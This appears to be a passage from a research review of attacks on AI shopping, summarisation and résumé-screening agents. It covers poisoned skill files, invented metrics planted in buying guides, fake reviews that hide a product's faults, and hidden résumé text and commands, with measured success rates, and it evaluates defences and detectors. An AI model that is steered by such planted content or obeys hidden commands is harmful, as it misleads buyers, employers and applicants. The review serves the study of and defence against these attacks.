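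The skill file is an instruction. Li and colleagues call skills "loadable instruction bundles", and the agent is supposed to follow them. But this isn't instruction injection, because the text is outside the items and the operator loaded it on purpose. A defence that stops a model from obeying commands in product descriptions therefore doesn't stop it from obeying its own guidelines. SkillShift's success rates don't measure what a seller can do with a listing. The attack is more like one that uses tool descriptions, where an outsider's text reaches the part of the agent that makes the plan.

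Li and colleagues ran six scanners on the altered skills, and none detected the attack. Three public skill registries also accepted the skills without an attack warning. When the added text openly ordered the agent to choose the target, four of the six scanners caught it in each task. An operator who only checks that the agent returns a valid answer will also miss SkillShift, because every choice in the main test was valid. The chosen package may still suit the job less well. A language model gave the code written under the altered skill an average quality score of 0.51, compared with 0.56 under the clean skill, but nobody ran the code.

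### An invented metric in a research report

A research agent has more freedom to pick up criteria from what it reads. It may start with a question such as "Which portable power station should I buy?" and learn from buying guides what a good one needs. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen et al., 2026), a survey that also reports an experiment, calls the attack that exploits this *agenda seeding*. The attacker publishes a buying guide that agrees with mainstream opinion about the best product but adds that reviewers overlook an important metric, which is fictitious. A laboratory report and a technical explainer then claim that the attacker's product leads on that metric by a wide margin. The guide never mentions the product, and none of the three pages contains an instruction.

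The experiment used five invented products in each of 20 categories. In every category, one product led on three of four ordinary criteria, and the target ranked third overall. The agent searched a closed collection of pages in three rounds and wrote a short report with a top recommendation. Luo and colleagues compared the invented metric with two other attacks that also used three pages. One praised the target as the best product, and the other added a command telling AI assistants to recommend it. The table shows how often the target became the top recommendation on three models, over 100 runs per figure.

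| Planted pages | Instruction? | 18 ordinary pages per category | 6 ordinary pages per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 0% |
| Praise for the target | No | 0% | 6% |
| Praise and a command | Yes | 5% | 1% |
| Invented metric | No | 16% | 28% |

The agent read the praise in every run and cited it in nearly all of them, but other pages contradicted it. The invented metric appeared on no other page, so nothing contradicted it. The contradicting pages may also explain why praise failed here while persuasive rewriting worked so well in the product-search experiment by Yin and colleagues, where the ranker had no independent reviews to compare with the sellers' own descriptions.

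At least 96% of the reports mentioned the metric, but the models differed in how often they recommended the target. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash mentioned the metric in every report but recommended the target in only 2.5% of runs with the larger set of pages and 7.5% with the smaller. Qwen3.8-Flash recommended the target in 22.5% and 47.5% of runs, respectively, and Kimi-K3 in 30% with either set.

Luo and colleagues then ran Qwen and DeepSeek with a detector that discarded any page containing commands to an AI. It caught all such pages and flagged no ordinary ones. With the invented metric, the agent still recommended the target in 20% of runs, the same rate as without the detector. Because it never recommended the target when there were no planted pages, the pages raised the target's chance of selection by 20 percentage points despite a defence against injected instructions. This directly measures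 a selection residual, though only for two models and a small artificial collection. The search engine was BM25, and the brands were invented, so the models had no prior knowledge to weigh against the planted pages.

Limiting the agent's follow-up searches to searches that resembled the original question didn't help, because a search for a power station's supposed stability index looks relevant. Telling the agent to cross-check its sources and distrust metrics that few of them mention cut the rate from 20% to 8.8%. It also made the agent less likely to recommend anything, so without any attack it named the best product in 86% of runs, down from 100%.

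### Planted agreement and true distractions

Cross-checking works only if the sources are independent, and an attacker can publish several pages that agree. Luo and colleagues tried a defence that marked a search as suspect if only one site had mentioned the term behind it. This lowered the target's rate from 20% to 15% without hurting ordinary recommendations. When the attacker introduced the metric on two sites instead of one, the defence barely lowered the rate, from 18.8% to 17.5%.

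Their survey describes two studies of such planted agreement. In HAE-GEO, Bi and colleagues tested ten search agents on about 72,000 clean pages plus 770 poisoned ones at each of three levels of difficulty. The poisoned pages ranged from isolated fakes to groups that cited each other. Agents were worse at recognising suspicious evidence when the planted pages supported each other. Agents prompted to verify claims checked more but seldom corrected their conclusions. The other study, Breadcrumbing, found that agents often dilute the effect of a single planted page by following up and cross-checking. The attack worked much better when the attacker could add one coordinated page to the results of every search, but that requires some control over the search results, which an ordinary seller doesn't have.

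A seller who can edit existing pages may not need to create new ones. According to the same survey, a study called WARP changed about 13 words on a forum or question-and-answer page that research agents already retrieved often. The open-source agents it tested retrieved the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs and cited it in 38% to 51% of their reports. A citation doesn't mean the conclusion changed, as the praise in Luo and colleagues' own experiment shows.

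Even accurate text can mislead an agent. Luo and colleagues report that in the Lazy Grounding study, true but distracting evidence lowered search agents' accuracy by 5.9 percentage points on average. This figure doesn't measure how far an attacker can move a chosen item, but it does mean that removing every false statement would not remove all the influence. A seller whose toaster has the longest power cord could publish accurate cord measurements, and an agent that read enough of them might start to treat cord length as important.

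### The hot-dog champion

In February 2026, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain tried something similar on public systems. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, he describes getting them to call him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. He published a ranking on his own website that put him first, based on a South Dakota contest that never took place. The other entrants were invented people and real reporters who had agreed to take part. He told Scientific American, in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the page's claims within 24 hours. According to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026), the article took 20 minutes to write and fooled Google's Gemini and AI Overviews, but not Anthropic's Claude.

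By these accounts, the page worked through a false claim rather than a command. It supplied both the criterion (the results of the contest) and the ranking, on a question that no other source addressed. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* points out that the subject was easy to dominate because, according to Google's data, practically no one searched for it. The test therefore confirms that a new page on an obscure subject can reach an AI answer within a day on live systems, a step that Davidson and colleagues only simulated. However, it was one journalist's informal trial, and it doesn't show that a single page could change the answer to "What is the best toaster?", for which the system would find many competing reviews.

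## Summarisation: how crafted reviews shape an aggregate

One planted page has to compete with many honest reviews of a toaster, but a seller can also write reviews. These can lead an agent to leave a drawback out of its list of the toaster's advantages and drawbacks, even if they contain no commands and the honest reviews are unchanged. A shopper who reads only that list can't see how many reviews support each sentence or who wrote them. Linking each sentence to its sources doesn't reveal a drawback that the list omits.

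### What one review can do

Suppose a toaster has 40 honest reviews, eight of which complain that it browns unevenly. In the simplest design, one model reads all the reviews together and writes the summary. A false review could claim that the uneven browning affected only an early batch and that the manufacturer has since fixed it. This gives the model a reason to discount all eight complaints without instructing it to do so. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on question answering, which gets the model to treat the correct answer as outdated and then supplies a false newer one. The effect of such a text depends on how the model interprets it, so no formula sets an upper limit on that effect.

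The other design, the map-reduce pattern, processes each review in an isolated call and counts the categories with ordinary code. The remark about the early batch then can't affect the complaints in other reviews. If $c$ of $n$ reviews name a fault, one extra review can only raise the share to $(c+1)/(n+1)$ or lower it to $c/(n+1)$. For the browning fault, the share would change from 20% to either 22.0% or 19.5%.

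A review written to fit every category gets this small gain in all of them. If there are six categories of advantages and an honest review fits 1.5 on average, the crafted review adds as much to the total as four honest ones. If the agent compares toasters by advantages per review, ten such reviews raise this toaster's figure from 1.5 to 2.4. The operator could instead give each review one vote, split among the categories it fits, but a careful reviewer who covers several points would then have less influence on each.

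Counting also ignores how serious a fault is. "The plug caught fire" and "it stopped working after a month" may both count as "unreliable", so a vivid false story has no more effect than a dull one. But a true report of a fire also counts as only one review in forty, and drops out of any summary that lists only common faults. If the operator makes an exception for dangerous faults, a seller can get "fire risk" into a rival's summary with a single false review.

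### Diluting a complaint

On a scale of 1 to 5, changing one of $n$ ratings moves the mean by at most $4/n$, or 0.1 for 40 reviews. A seller is more likely to add reviews than to change them. If the honest ratings average $\mu$ and he adds $m$ five-star ratings, the new mean is

$$\frac{n\mu+5m}{n+m}.$$

With 40 reviews averaging 3.2, ten false five-star reviews raise the mean to 3.56.

The same ten reviews distort the list of faults more. They lower the share of reviews that complain of uneven browning from 20% (8 of 40) to 16% (8 of 50). If the agent reports only faults that more than 18% of reviewers mention, uneven browning disappears from the summary, even though all eight complaints are still on the page and the agent has read and classified each one correctly.

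The seller doesn't even need ten. A fault falls below a threshold $t$ when

$$m>\frac{c}{t}-n,$$

which here is 4.4, so five false reviews are enough. They don't have to mention browning. It takes more work to invent a fault for a rival: with 40 honest reviews and no existing complaints, a seller needs nine false ones to pass 18%.

Five false reviews would make up 11% of the new total. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study by the UK's Department for Business and Trade, which found that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping platforms is probably fake, and that most of these are positive. So hiding this fault would take about the same share of false reviews as a typical product may already have.

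### Median and trimmed mean

The obvious fix is to use an average that gives less weight to extreme ratings. The table compares three averages for one possible set of 40 honest ratings with a mean of 3.2: five 1s, seven 2s, eleven 3s, nine 4s and eight 5s. The trimmed mean drops the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of the ratings (each rounded down) and averages the rest.

| False five-star reviews added | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
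|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.20 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 3.40 | 3 | 3.49 |
| 10 | 3.56 | 4 | 3.70 |
| 25 | 3.89 | 5 | 4.08 |

The first five false reviews don't change the median, but seven raise it by a full star. The trimmed mean does worse than the ordinary mean in this example, rising by 0.45 instead of 0.36 with ten false reviews. Trimming works against values that stand out, and a false five-star rating looks just like the eight honest five-star ratings. Trimming also removes one-star ratings, which are all honest here.

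As long as fewer than half the ratings are false, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest ratings. This is useful when honest ratings are close together, but here they already range from 1 to 5, so it doesn't rule out any value. Once false ratings outnumber honest ones, the seller can set the median to any rating he likes.

A median wouldn't help with faults either. The median of yes-or-no answers is the majority answer, so it would leave out a fault that only 20% of buyers mention.

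### Telling false reviews from real ones

Removing the false reviews before counting would be simpler. Meng and colleagues tested whether people or language models can recognise them. They took 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 fake ones. To make the fakes convincing, they first studied several thousand real reviews, then told the model to vary the length, keep the tone casual and add occasional spelling mistakes. The reviews contained no commands to an AI.

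Of a sample of UK adults, 288 judged all 50 reviews. These participants were right 50.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised 65.8% of the real reviews but only 35.8% of the generated ones. Their average confidence was 67 out of 100, and the more confident participants were no more accurate.

Seven leading models from early 2025 judged the same reviews and scored between 35.6% and 50.0%. They called most of the reviews real. Grok-3 called every one real, and o1 almost never recognised the reviews it had generated.

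A filter based on these judgements would barely reduce the share of generated reviews, or would increase it. Suppose a page has 40 real reviews and ten generated ones, a generated share of 20%. Removing every review that people flagged would leave about 26 real and six generated reviews, and the generated share would still be 19.6%. On average, the models flagged 9% of the generated reviews and 17% of the real ones, so their filter would raise the generated share to about 21.5%.

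The errors also followed patterns that a seller could exploit. People were suspicious of glowing reviews and more easily fooled by negative ones, which favours a seller who posts fake complaints about a rival. The longer a generated review was, the more likely the models were to accept it.

The test used only 50 reviews and is weak evidence of how well current models would do. The models also worked from a simple prompt. Meng and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained to detect generated reviews did well, and studies suggesting that such detectors can fail when the model that wrote the text is unknown. The test also measured authorship rather than honesty. A satisfied customer may have a model write up her experience, and a seller can pay people to write false reviews.

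Sellers may already use models for this. *The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (2026) tracked the volume of reviews after sudden changes in the supply of language models and found a brief rise in the concentration of one-star and five-star reviews. The rise would fit sellers praising themselves and attacking rivals, but the data don't show who wrote the reviews or why.

### What happens to a model's summary

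The arithmetic above applies to counting. When one model reads all the reviews and writes a summary freely, only experiments can show how false reviews affect it, and few have been done. Nobody seems to have published a test that adds false reviews containing no commands to a set and measures how the summary changes, or one that compares vivid reviews with dull ones.

Instructions planted in reviews work when nothing blocks them. *ObliInjection* (2025) planted them in Amazon reviews and got models to summarise the product as useless, amazing or average, whichever the attacker wanted, in at least 97.7% of cases. The result doesn't measure how much influence an attacker keeps once a defence blocks the instructions.

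The closest evidence on reviews without commands concerns product choices. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), five models chose between a better and a worse product. Without reviews, the average probability of choosing the worse one was 9.1%. It rose to 19.9% when the models also read a review that either criticised the better product or praised the worse one. Which product the review was about mattered much more than whether the review was praise or criticism. Moving a review from the better product to the worse one raised the worse one's probability by 16.9 percentage points, while turning criticism into praise raised the reviewed product's probability by only 2.2 points. Even criticism of the worse product made all five models more likely to choose it. A seller who posts complaints about a rival might therefore help the rival, at least with an agent that picks a product directly.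 Complaints could well affect a written list of drawbacks differently.

The order of the reviews probably affects a summary less than the order of the items affects a ranking. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) cites earlier work in which summaries of tweets favoured whichever dialect group came first. Two newer tests found little effect. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had GPT-5-mini and a Qwen3 model summarise 500 or 1,000 public comments, and a comment's position made no consistent difference to how well the summary represented it. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports minimal position effects for news summaries across 13 open models. None of these tests used product reviews.

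Models also distort reviews when nobody is attacking. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested older models on Amazon reviews and media interviews. Most of them changed the framing, for example from positive to neutral, in about 15% of summaries, and they tended to tone down praise for products. Any experiment with false reviews would have to measure their effect against this baseline distortion.

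Dilution may be worse in free-form summaries than in counts. According to research cited in *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026), models tend to give majority views too much weight. The paper proposes classifying the opinions first and giving the model a balanced selection. If the selection always includes some complaints, extra praise can't push them all out. But balancing also gives a few false complaints on a rival's page more prominence than their number deserves.

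### Answering from each source separately

Some defences guarantee that a few bad texts can't change the result, whatever they contain. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first such defence for retrieval-augmented generation, called RobustRAG. It answers the question from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers, using a vote for multiple-choice questions. If the leading answer among the benign passages is ahead by more than $k'$ votes, $k'$ malicious passages can't overturn it.

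Free-text answers are harder to combine because two correct answers may use different words. In one version, a program extracts the keywords from each isolated answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and gives a model only the frequent ones to write from. The other version adds up the isolated calls' predictions at every token. Each call can add at most 1 to a token's total, so a malicious passage can change the result only where the leading totals are close.

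Xiang and colleagues tested this with ten passages, one of which the attacker could write freely with full knowledge of the system. On multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG was guaranteed to answer correctly in 69% to 71% of cases. For short written answers, the guarantee covered 26% to 38%. These are worst-case figures. On questions about current events, planted false content succeeded in 76% to 80% of cases without the defence and 3% to 15% with it, while planted commands fell from 66–97% to 5–15%. (The models were small ones from 2023.)

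The guarantee can hold only if honest passages with useful information outnumber the malicious ones. It covered nothing when five of the ten passages were malicious. Xiang and colleagues consider a small number of malicious passages realistic for web search, since an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. A seller can gain a majority much more easily by adding reviews to his own product page.

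Reviews are also vulnerable because most of them don't address any given question. Suppose eight of the 40 honest reviews say the toaster browns unevenly, five say it browns well, and 27 don't mention browning. "Unevenly" leads by three votes, so a guarantee covers at most two false reviews, and four would reverse the answer. Those four would be almost a quarter of the opinions on browning, but only 9% of all the reviews.

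The keyword version happens to prevent dilution. With the settings for short answers, it keeps any keyword that appears in at least three isolated answers (fewer if most passages produce no answer). Eight complaints would therefore survive any amount of praise, provided the agent reads every review, not just the newest fifty. But three false complaints are enough to add a fault to a rival's summary. With a fixed threshold, the summary of a popular toaster with 4,000 reviews would also list nearly every possible fault.

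RobustRAG is less suited to writing long texts. When it wrote short biographies without an attack, quality fell by 1 to 15 points on a 100-point scale. Xiang and colleagues say summarisation needs improvement.

PRA-RAG, a newer method from Tan and colleagues, avoids running the model once per passage. It forms many small groups of the retrieved texts, embeds each group, and looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups. It then passes on a weighted average of the texts in the group at the centre. On one collection, with 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, the attack succeeded 1% of the time and accuracy was 71%.

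PRA-RAG needs most *groups* to be free of planted texts, which is a stricter condition than it sounds. If $\varepsilon$ of $K$ texts are planted and each group has $s$ members, the condition is

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{s}>\frac12\binom{K}{s}.$$

If ten texts are divided into every possible group of three, one planted text leaves 84 of the 120 groups free of planted text, but two leave only 56, which is fewer than half. With 40 honest and ten false reviews, the condition that most groups be clean barely holds for groups of three and fails for groups of four. Part of the argument also assumes that planted and genuine texts are separated in the embedding space, and a seller who imitates real reviews would try to prevent that separation.

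PRA-RAG would be a poor fit for the toaster agent even if it kept out every false review. It relies on what most texts have in common, which suits a question with one right answer. But even without an attacker, it could drop a fault that one buyer in five reports.

### Scoring sources by agreement

*Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) proposes Truthful Text Summarization (TTS), a method meant to give sources an incentive to be honest. TTS scores each source on whether its claims agree with those of other sources in an informative way, then discards low-scoring sources and writes the summary from the rest. To score a source, it drafts a summary from other sources, splits the draft into single claims, and has a model determine whether each source supports, contradicts or ignores each claim. Because the draft leaves out the source being scored, that source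 can't influence which claims it is judged on.

Plain agreement would reward sources that all say the same thing regardless of the facts. TTS therefore measures how often two sources take the same position on the *same* claim and subtracts how often their positions match on *different* claims. Two sources that contradict everything match equally often in both comparisons, so their score is zero. Under Jiang and colleagues' assumptions, the expected score for sources $i$ and $j$ is

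$$2\pi(1-\pi)\,\alpha_i\alpha_j\,\eta_i\eta_j,$$

averaged over the claims. Here $\pi$ is the share of claims that are true, $\alpha$ is the share a source takes a position on, and $\eta$ runs from 1 for a source that is always right to −1 for one that is always wrong.

In the main tests, each question came with four accurate documents, one accurate but very short document, and two deceptive documents, only one of which contained commands. TTS raised the share of correct answers from 25.1% to 72.3% on one set of questions and from 15.6% to 77.1% on another. These figures don't separate the two kinds of attack. The accurate documents were paraphrases of a single reference text, so they agreed far more than independent reviewers would.

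Results for deception without commands were less encouraging in a small test with real web pages and 43 questions. The deceptive page without commands had an average score of 0.047, just below the accurate pages, which averaged between 0.049 and 0.065. The page with hidden commands averaged 0.021.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a coordinated group of four texts that contradicted every claim because each contained a command to do so. A simple majority rule gave the group the highest scores, and 9.5% of answers were correct. TTS scored the group close to zero, and 74.2% were correct. The test didn't cover a group of false reviewers, who would all support the same claims and deny the same others.

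Suppose half the claims about the toaster are true, and each of 40 honest reviewers is always right but comments on only a fifth of the claims. Ten false reviewers comment on every claim and are always wrong. Under the formula, two honest reviewers have an expected score of 0.02 with each other, two false ones 0.5, and a mixed pair −0.1. An honest reviewer's average score with all the others is therefore about −0.004, and a false reviewer's is about 0.010. Any cutoff between these figures would discard the honest reviews and keep the false ones. On average, eight honest reviewers and ten false ones comment on each claim, so the false reviewers are the majority of those commenting.

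This breaks the guarantee's assumption that the other sources are informative on average. Copying also breaks its assumption that sources make their errors independently. Jiang and colleagues describe these assumptions as an idealisation and aim only to make manipulation harder and less rewarding.

A careful seller would lie about only some things. A review that is false about browning but accurate about the colour, the cord and the price would agree with the honest reviews on most claims and get a good score. TTS keeps or discards whole sources, so it would keep the lie too. The guarantee covers only authors who misreport a substantial share of the claims they address. TTS might also discard an accurate review from the owner of one of the few faulty toasters, because she would contradict most other buyers.

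RobustRAG, PRA-RAG and TTS all work better when a seller can add fewer reviews, and the shop can limit that number more easily than the agent can. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems need trustworthy proof of purchase. If only buyers could post reviews and the toaster cost $40, the five reviews that hide the browning fault would require $200 in purchases. But a seller who bought his own toasters would get most of that back. He would lose only the shop's commission and the shipping, though he would also have to run five accounts that don't look related.

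## Candidate screening: what has been measured in hiring

A job applicant normally submits only one résumé but controls the whole file, including any parts the recruiter never sees. Hiring is one of the few settings where researchers have counted how often real people try to influence the screening.

### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

Zhang and colleagues searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, for text hidden from human readers. Of these, 83,277 came from the company's candidate-matching product between July 2024 and November 2025. The other 113,405 came from several employers' applicant tracking systems (databases of job applications) and go back to July 2019.

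Their main detector first uses ordinary code to flag text smaller than 4 points, text almost the same colour as its background, and text that leaves hardly any visible marks when the page is rendered. About 2% of résumés contain such text. GPT-5 then reads only the flagged passages and classifies each as an attempt to influence screening or an accident, such as a leftover watermark. A second detector uses a vision model to compare the extracted text with images of the pages and identify text missing from the images. It costs 134 times as much per résumé, so Zhang and colleagues used it only to check the first.

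The main detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.03% of the total, with rates of 1.19% for the matching product and 0.91% for the tracking systems. Zhang and colleagues call this a conservative lower bound, but the detector flagged some résumés wrongly and may have missed others. Their manual checks imply that about 14% of the flags were false, and removing those would lower the overall rate to about 0.9%. They also read 100 résumés that neither detector had flagged and found no hidden text. With a sample that small, the miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, so the true rate could be several times higher. The count also excludes visible manipulation, such as listing an invented licence.

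The rate peaked and then declined in Zhang and colleagues' data, although they write in their abstract that it rose noticeably over the past one to two years. In the tracking systems, it stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from late 2019 to late 2023, jumped to about 1.2% in 2024, and was back at 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, it fell from around 1.5% to 1.0%, but the estimated number of such résumés per month still grew because the number of applications did. They suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, but they could not test either explanation.

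They list four ways to hide text: matching its colour to the background, shrinking it to about 1 point, placing it off the page or behind something else, and putting it in a layer of the PDF that extraction software reads but PDF viewers don't display. They don't report how common each is, but most of the examples they print use white or low-contrast text.

Data injections made up 90.5% of the cases in the matching product and 95.7% in the tracking systems. Based on these shares, only about 140 of the 196,682 résumés, or seven in every 10,000, contained a hidden command. The most common hidden content was a list of skills. Other applicants hid invented experience, certificates, or requirements copied word for word from the job advertisement. Some of these résumés date from 2019, when the target must have been keyword search. None of the hidden commands looked like the strings that optimisation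 programs produce, so the white-box attacks that researchers use on rankers don't seem to have reached real résumés.

Nobody knows whether the hidden text helped the applicants, because the résumé data did not include hiring decisions and Zhang and colleagues chose not to test the text on live systems.

### One sentence, from one applicant or from ten

Baxi and colleagues measured the effect of added text that makes no specific claim. They compared a sentence of praise with a command, using two pools of ten synthetic résumés. In the similar pool, all ten applicants had five years of experience, the minimum for the job. In the mixed pool, five had ten years and five had five.

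The table shows how many places one applicant gained on average when he added the sentence. The figures in brackets are the share of runs in which he moved up.

| Pool and applicant | DeepSeek-V3.2, description | DeepSeek-V3.2, command | GPT-4o-mini, description | GPT-4o-mini, command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar pool | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| Mixed pool, ten years | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
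| Mixed pool, five years | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

Baxi and colleagues conclude that the text helps most when candidates are similar. This holds for the description but not for the command on DeepSeek-V3.2, where the average gain was 4.2 places in the mixed pool and about the same in the similar pool. The small gains of the more experienced applicants are also partly a ceiling effect. If the model otherwise ranks by experience, these applicants start in third place on average, so their average gain can't exceed two places.

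The paper's statement that weaker candidates "occasionally" outrank stronger ones is too mild for DeepSeek-V3.2. The five less experienced applicants can't start lower than eighth place on average, so an applicant who gained 6.5 places by adding the command finished between first and second on average, ahead of nearly everyone with twice his experience. The description was less reliable, but it moved him up by more than seven places on average in the runs where it worked. That would usually be enough to displace someone better qualified from a five-person shortlist.

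The advantage disappears as more applicants use the same sentence. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the share who moved up approached zero once about eight of the ten had added it. Competition for places explains part of this. If the sentence always put its users above everyone else, $m$ users in a pool of ten would gain

$$\frac{10-m}{2}$$

places each on average, which is 4.5 for one user, 2.5 for five and 1 for eight. But with eight users, about two thirds of them should still move up at least one place. That hardly any did suggests that the sentence also counts for less when the model sees it in most of the résumés.

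This saturation currently gives employers little protection, because hiding text in a résumé helps most when few applicants do it. If about 1% do, a pool of 200 contains about two. The experiment also didn't cover the hidden skills lists that real applicants prefer.

### Invented experience compared with commands

Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, used a setup closer to what real applicants do. They collected LinkedIn profiles and job postings and used embeddings to match each profile with jobs it roughly suited. A model graded the applicant in 150 of these pairs as no match, a potential match or a strong match. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the grade.

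They tried four kinds of added text. The first was a hidden list of keywords from the job posting. The second was a hidden, invented job that used the required skills, along with an unsupported claim that the applicant met every requirement. Neither contained a command. The third was a command to treat the applicant as a strong match. The fourth was an attempt to change the criteria from inside an item, using hidden text that claimed the employer had relaxed the requirements, mixed with commands to accept everyone.

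Mu and colleagues tested nine models in twelve configurations. The invented job raised the grade more often than the plain command in ten of the twelve. Excluding GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning, success rates were 7% to 23% for the keywords, 17% to 46% for the invented job, 8% to 39% for the command, and 33% to 98% for the false requirements. A defence that removed every command would therefore leave one of the more effective attacks in place.

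The two GPT-5 configurations with minimal reasoning raised the grade in 82% to nearly 100% of cases, whichever text was added. Mu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's safety training might be responsible. Alternatively, almost any added text might have changed these models' grades, and a test with a neutral paragraph would settle that. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini raised the grade in only about 21% of cases.

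The most effective place in the résumé for an attack varied by model. Fields such as the applicant's name or current job title worked best in six of the twelve configurations, and the end of the résumé in four. An operator who cleans only the main text would miss attacks in those fields.

The grades were unreliable. When three of the models graded the same 463 pairs without an attack, one accepted 80% of the applicants and another accepted 20%. Three people with hiring experience agreed on only 20 of 61 pairs. On the pairs that all three people rejected, the models accepted the applicant 5% of the time without an attack and 42% with one. The 42% is an average across all four kinds of text. The choice of model mattered at least as much as most of the attacks.

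### Defences and false qualifications

General detectors of injected instructions do badly on résumés. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 résumés, of which 100 contained hidden text. Prompt Guard found five of the 100, and PromptArmor, which asks a language model to look for injections, found seven. DataSentinel found 87 but also flagged nearly every résumé without hidden text. Most of the hidden text contained no command, and a hidden list of skills looks like any other once software has extracted it. Detectors that compare the extracted text with the visible page can find hidden text because they don't depend on its content.

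Mu and colleagues tested two defences that work on the model instead. One adds a rule to the prompt telling the model to reject anyone who tries to cheat. The other, FIDS (Foreign Instruction Detection through Separation), trains the model further on general texts with unrelated instructions inserted, so that it learns to point out instructions that don't belong. The table shows how often each attack still raised the grade and, in the last row, how many honest applicants the model accepted.

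| Added text | Command? | No defence | Prompt rule | FIDS | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden keywords | No | 16% | 8% | 12% | 7% |
| Hidden invented job | No | 41% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| Command to accept | Yes | 31% | 19% | 16% | 9% |
| False job requirements | Partly | 81% | 81% | 55% | 41% |
| *Honest applicants accepted* | – | 46% | 34% | 36% | 27% |

Neither defence checks facts, so it is surprising that either helped against an invented job. Mu and colleagues gave the model the formatting code along with the words, including labels that marked the content as hidden, which may explain the result. White text in a real PDF normally reaches the model as ordinary words, with no sign of their colour, so the defences would probably do worse there. Mu and colleagues didn't test false claims in visible text.

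The defences led the model to reject many honest applicants. With both on, acceptances fell by about two fifths. Part of the apparent protection may be harsher grading, because a model that accepts fewer people will also accept fewer cheats.

*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) separates the résumé from the operator's instructions without retraining the model. The software first discards everything a browser wouldn't display. It then removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters from other alphabets, and blanks out phrases that resemble commands to the screener. Finally, it puts the remaining text between reserved markers and tells the model never to follow instructions found there. It also deletes any copies of the markers from the résumé so an applicant can't end the marked section early.

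Barach tested this on 104 synthetic documents, 72 of which contained commands. All 72 commands changed the outcome without the defence, and none did with it. The three filtering steps alone let through 16.7% of the attacks, while the markers alone stopped every one. However, the screener was a simple program, not a language model, and one of its fixed rules was to ignore commands between the markers, so the markers were certain to stop every attack. Barach acknowledges that a real model would follow this rule only partly, but argues that the test still shows separation to be more effective than filtering. The test can't show this, because the rule guaranteed that result.

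ResumeShield's filter removes a hidden list of skills as readily as a hidden command. Its markers don't protect against such a list, because the model is supposed to treat everything between them as evidence about the applicant. Barach explicitly excludes visible false claims, treating them as a matter for verification. The first version of ResumeShield also can't read PDFs, the format of the résumés that Zhang and colleagues examined.

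ResumeShield's detector missed four of the 72 commands, and all four were visible and unusually worded. Barach concludes that applicants face a "concealment dilemma", in which hiding a command makes it detectable and showing it exposes the applicant to any recruiter who reads the page. This dilemma applies to commands, but an applicant who falsely claims ten years' experience in visible text doesn't face it, because recruiters expect résumés to list experience.

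### When the screener prefers its own style

Applicants may gain an advantage by having the screener's own model polish their résumés, which none of these defences addresses. Xu and colleagues estimated this advantage using 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models became common. Several models each rewrote the summary at the top of every résumé, using the facts in the rest of the document. A model then compared two summaries of the same person, one of which it had written, and chose the one it judged stronger.

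Their headline measure of bias, 67% to 82% for comparisons with human writing, is a gap between two selection rates. If a model picks its own summary with probability $p$, it picks the other with probability $1-p$, and the gap is

$$p-(1-p)=2p-1.$$

A gap of 82% therefore means the model chose its own summary 91% of the time, and a gap of 67% means it did so about 84% of the time.

Models may simply write better summaries than people do, so Xu and colleagues controlled for features such as length, tone and complexity, and had 18 people judge some of the pairs. For most of the larger models, the gap stayed above 65% after these controls. Preferences between one model's writing and another's were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own summaries to those of a Llama model, while GPT-4o had no consistent preference when the alternative came from another model.

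The screeners saw only the two summaries, without the work history that would normally accompany them. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when screeners also see the candidate's CV. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates across ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the candidates from 1 to 10. When they saw only the letter, the most favoured writer, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gained 0.45 points over the average. When they also saw the CV, the largest advantage was 0.12 points. For comparison, when the models saw only CVs, well-suited candidates scored an average of 2.25 points higher than moderately suited ones.

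Self-preference was also small, though it became more noticeable relative to these general preferences. With the CV present, DeepSeek V4 Flash gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points and GPT-5-mini gave its own 0.19, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no preference for its own. Pagan and colleagues attribute most of the pattern to measurable features, such as readability and similarity to the wording of the job advertisement. They found little sign that the evaluators recognised anything else.

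Small differences in score can still decide who gets an interview. In the worst combination, the stronger candidates used a model whose letters scored poorly and the weaker ones used a model whose letters scored well, and about 1.8 of 25 strong candidates lost their place. Letters from the two small models that people can run free on a laptop scored lowest, so applicants without a paid subscription may be at a disadvantage.

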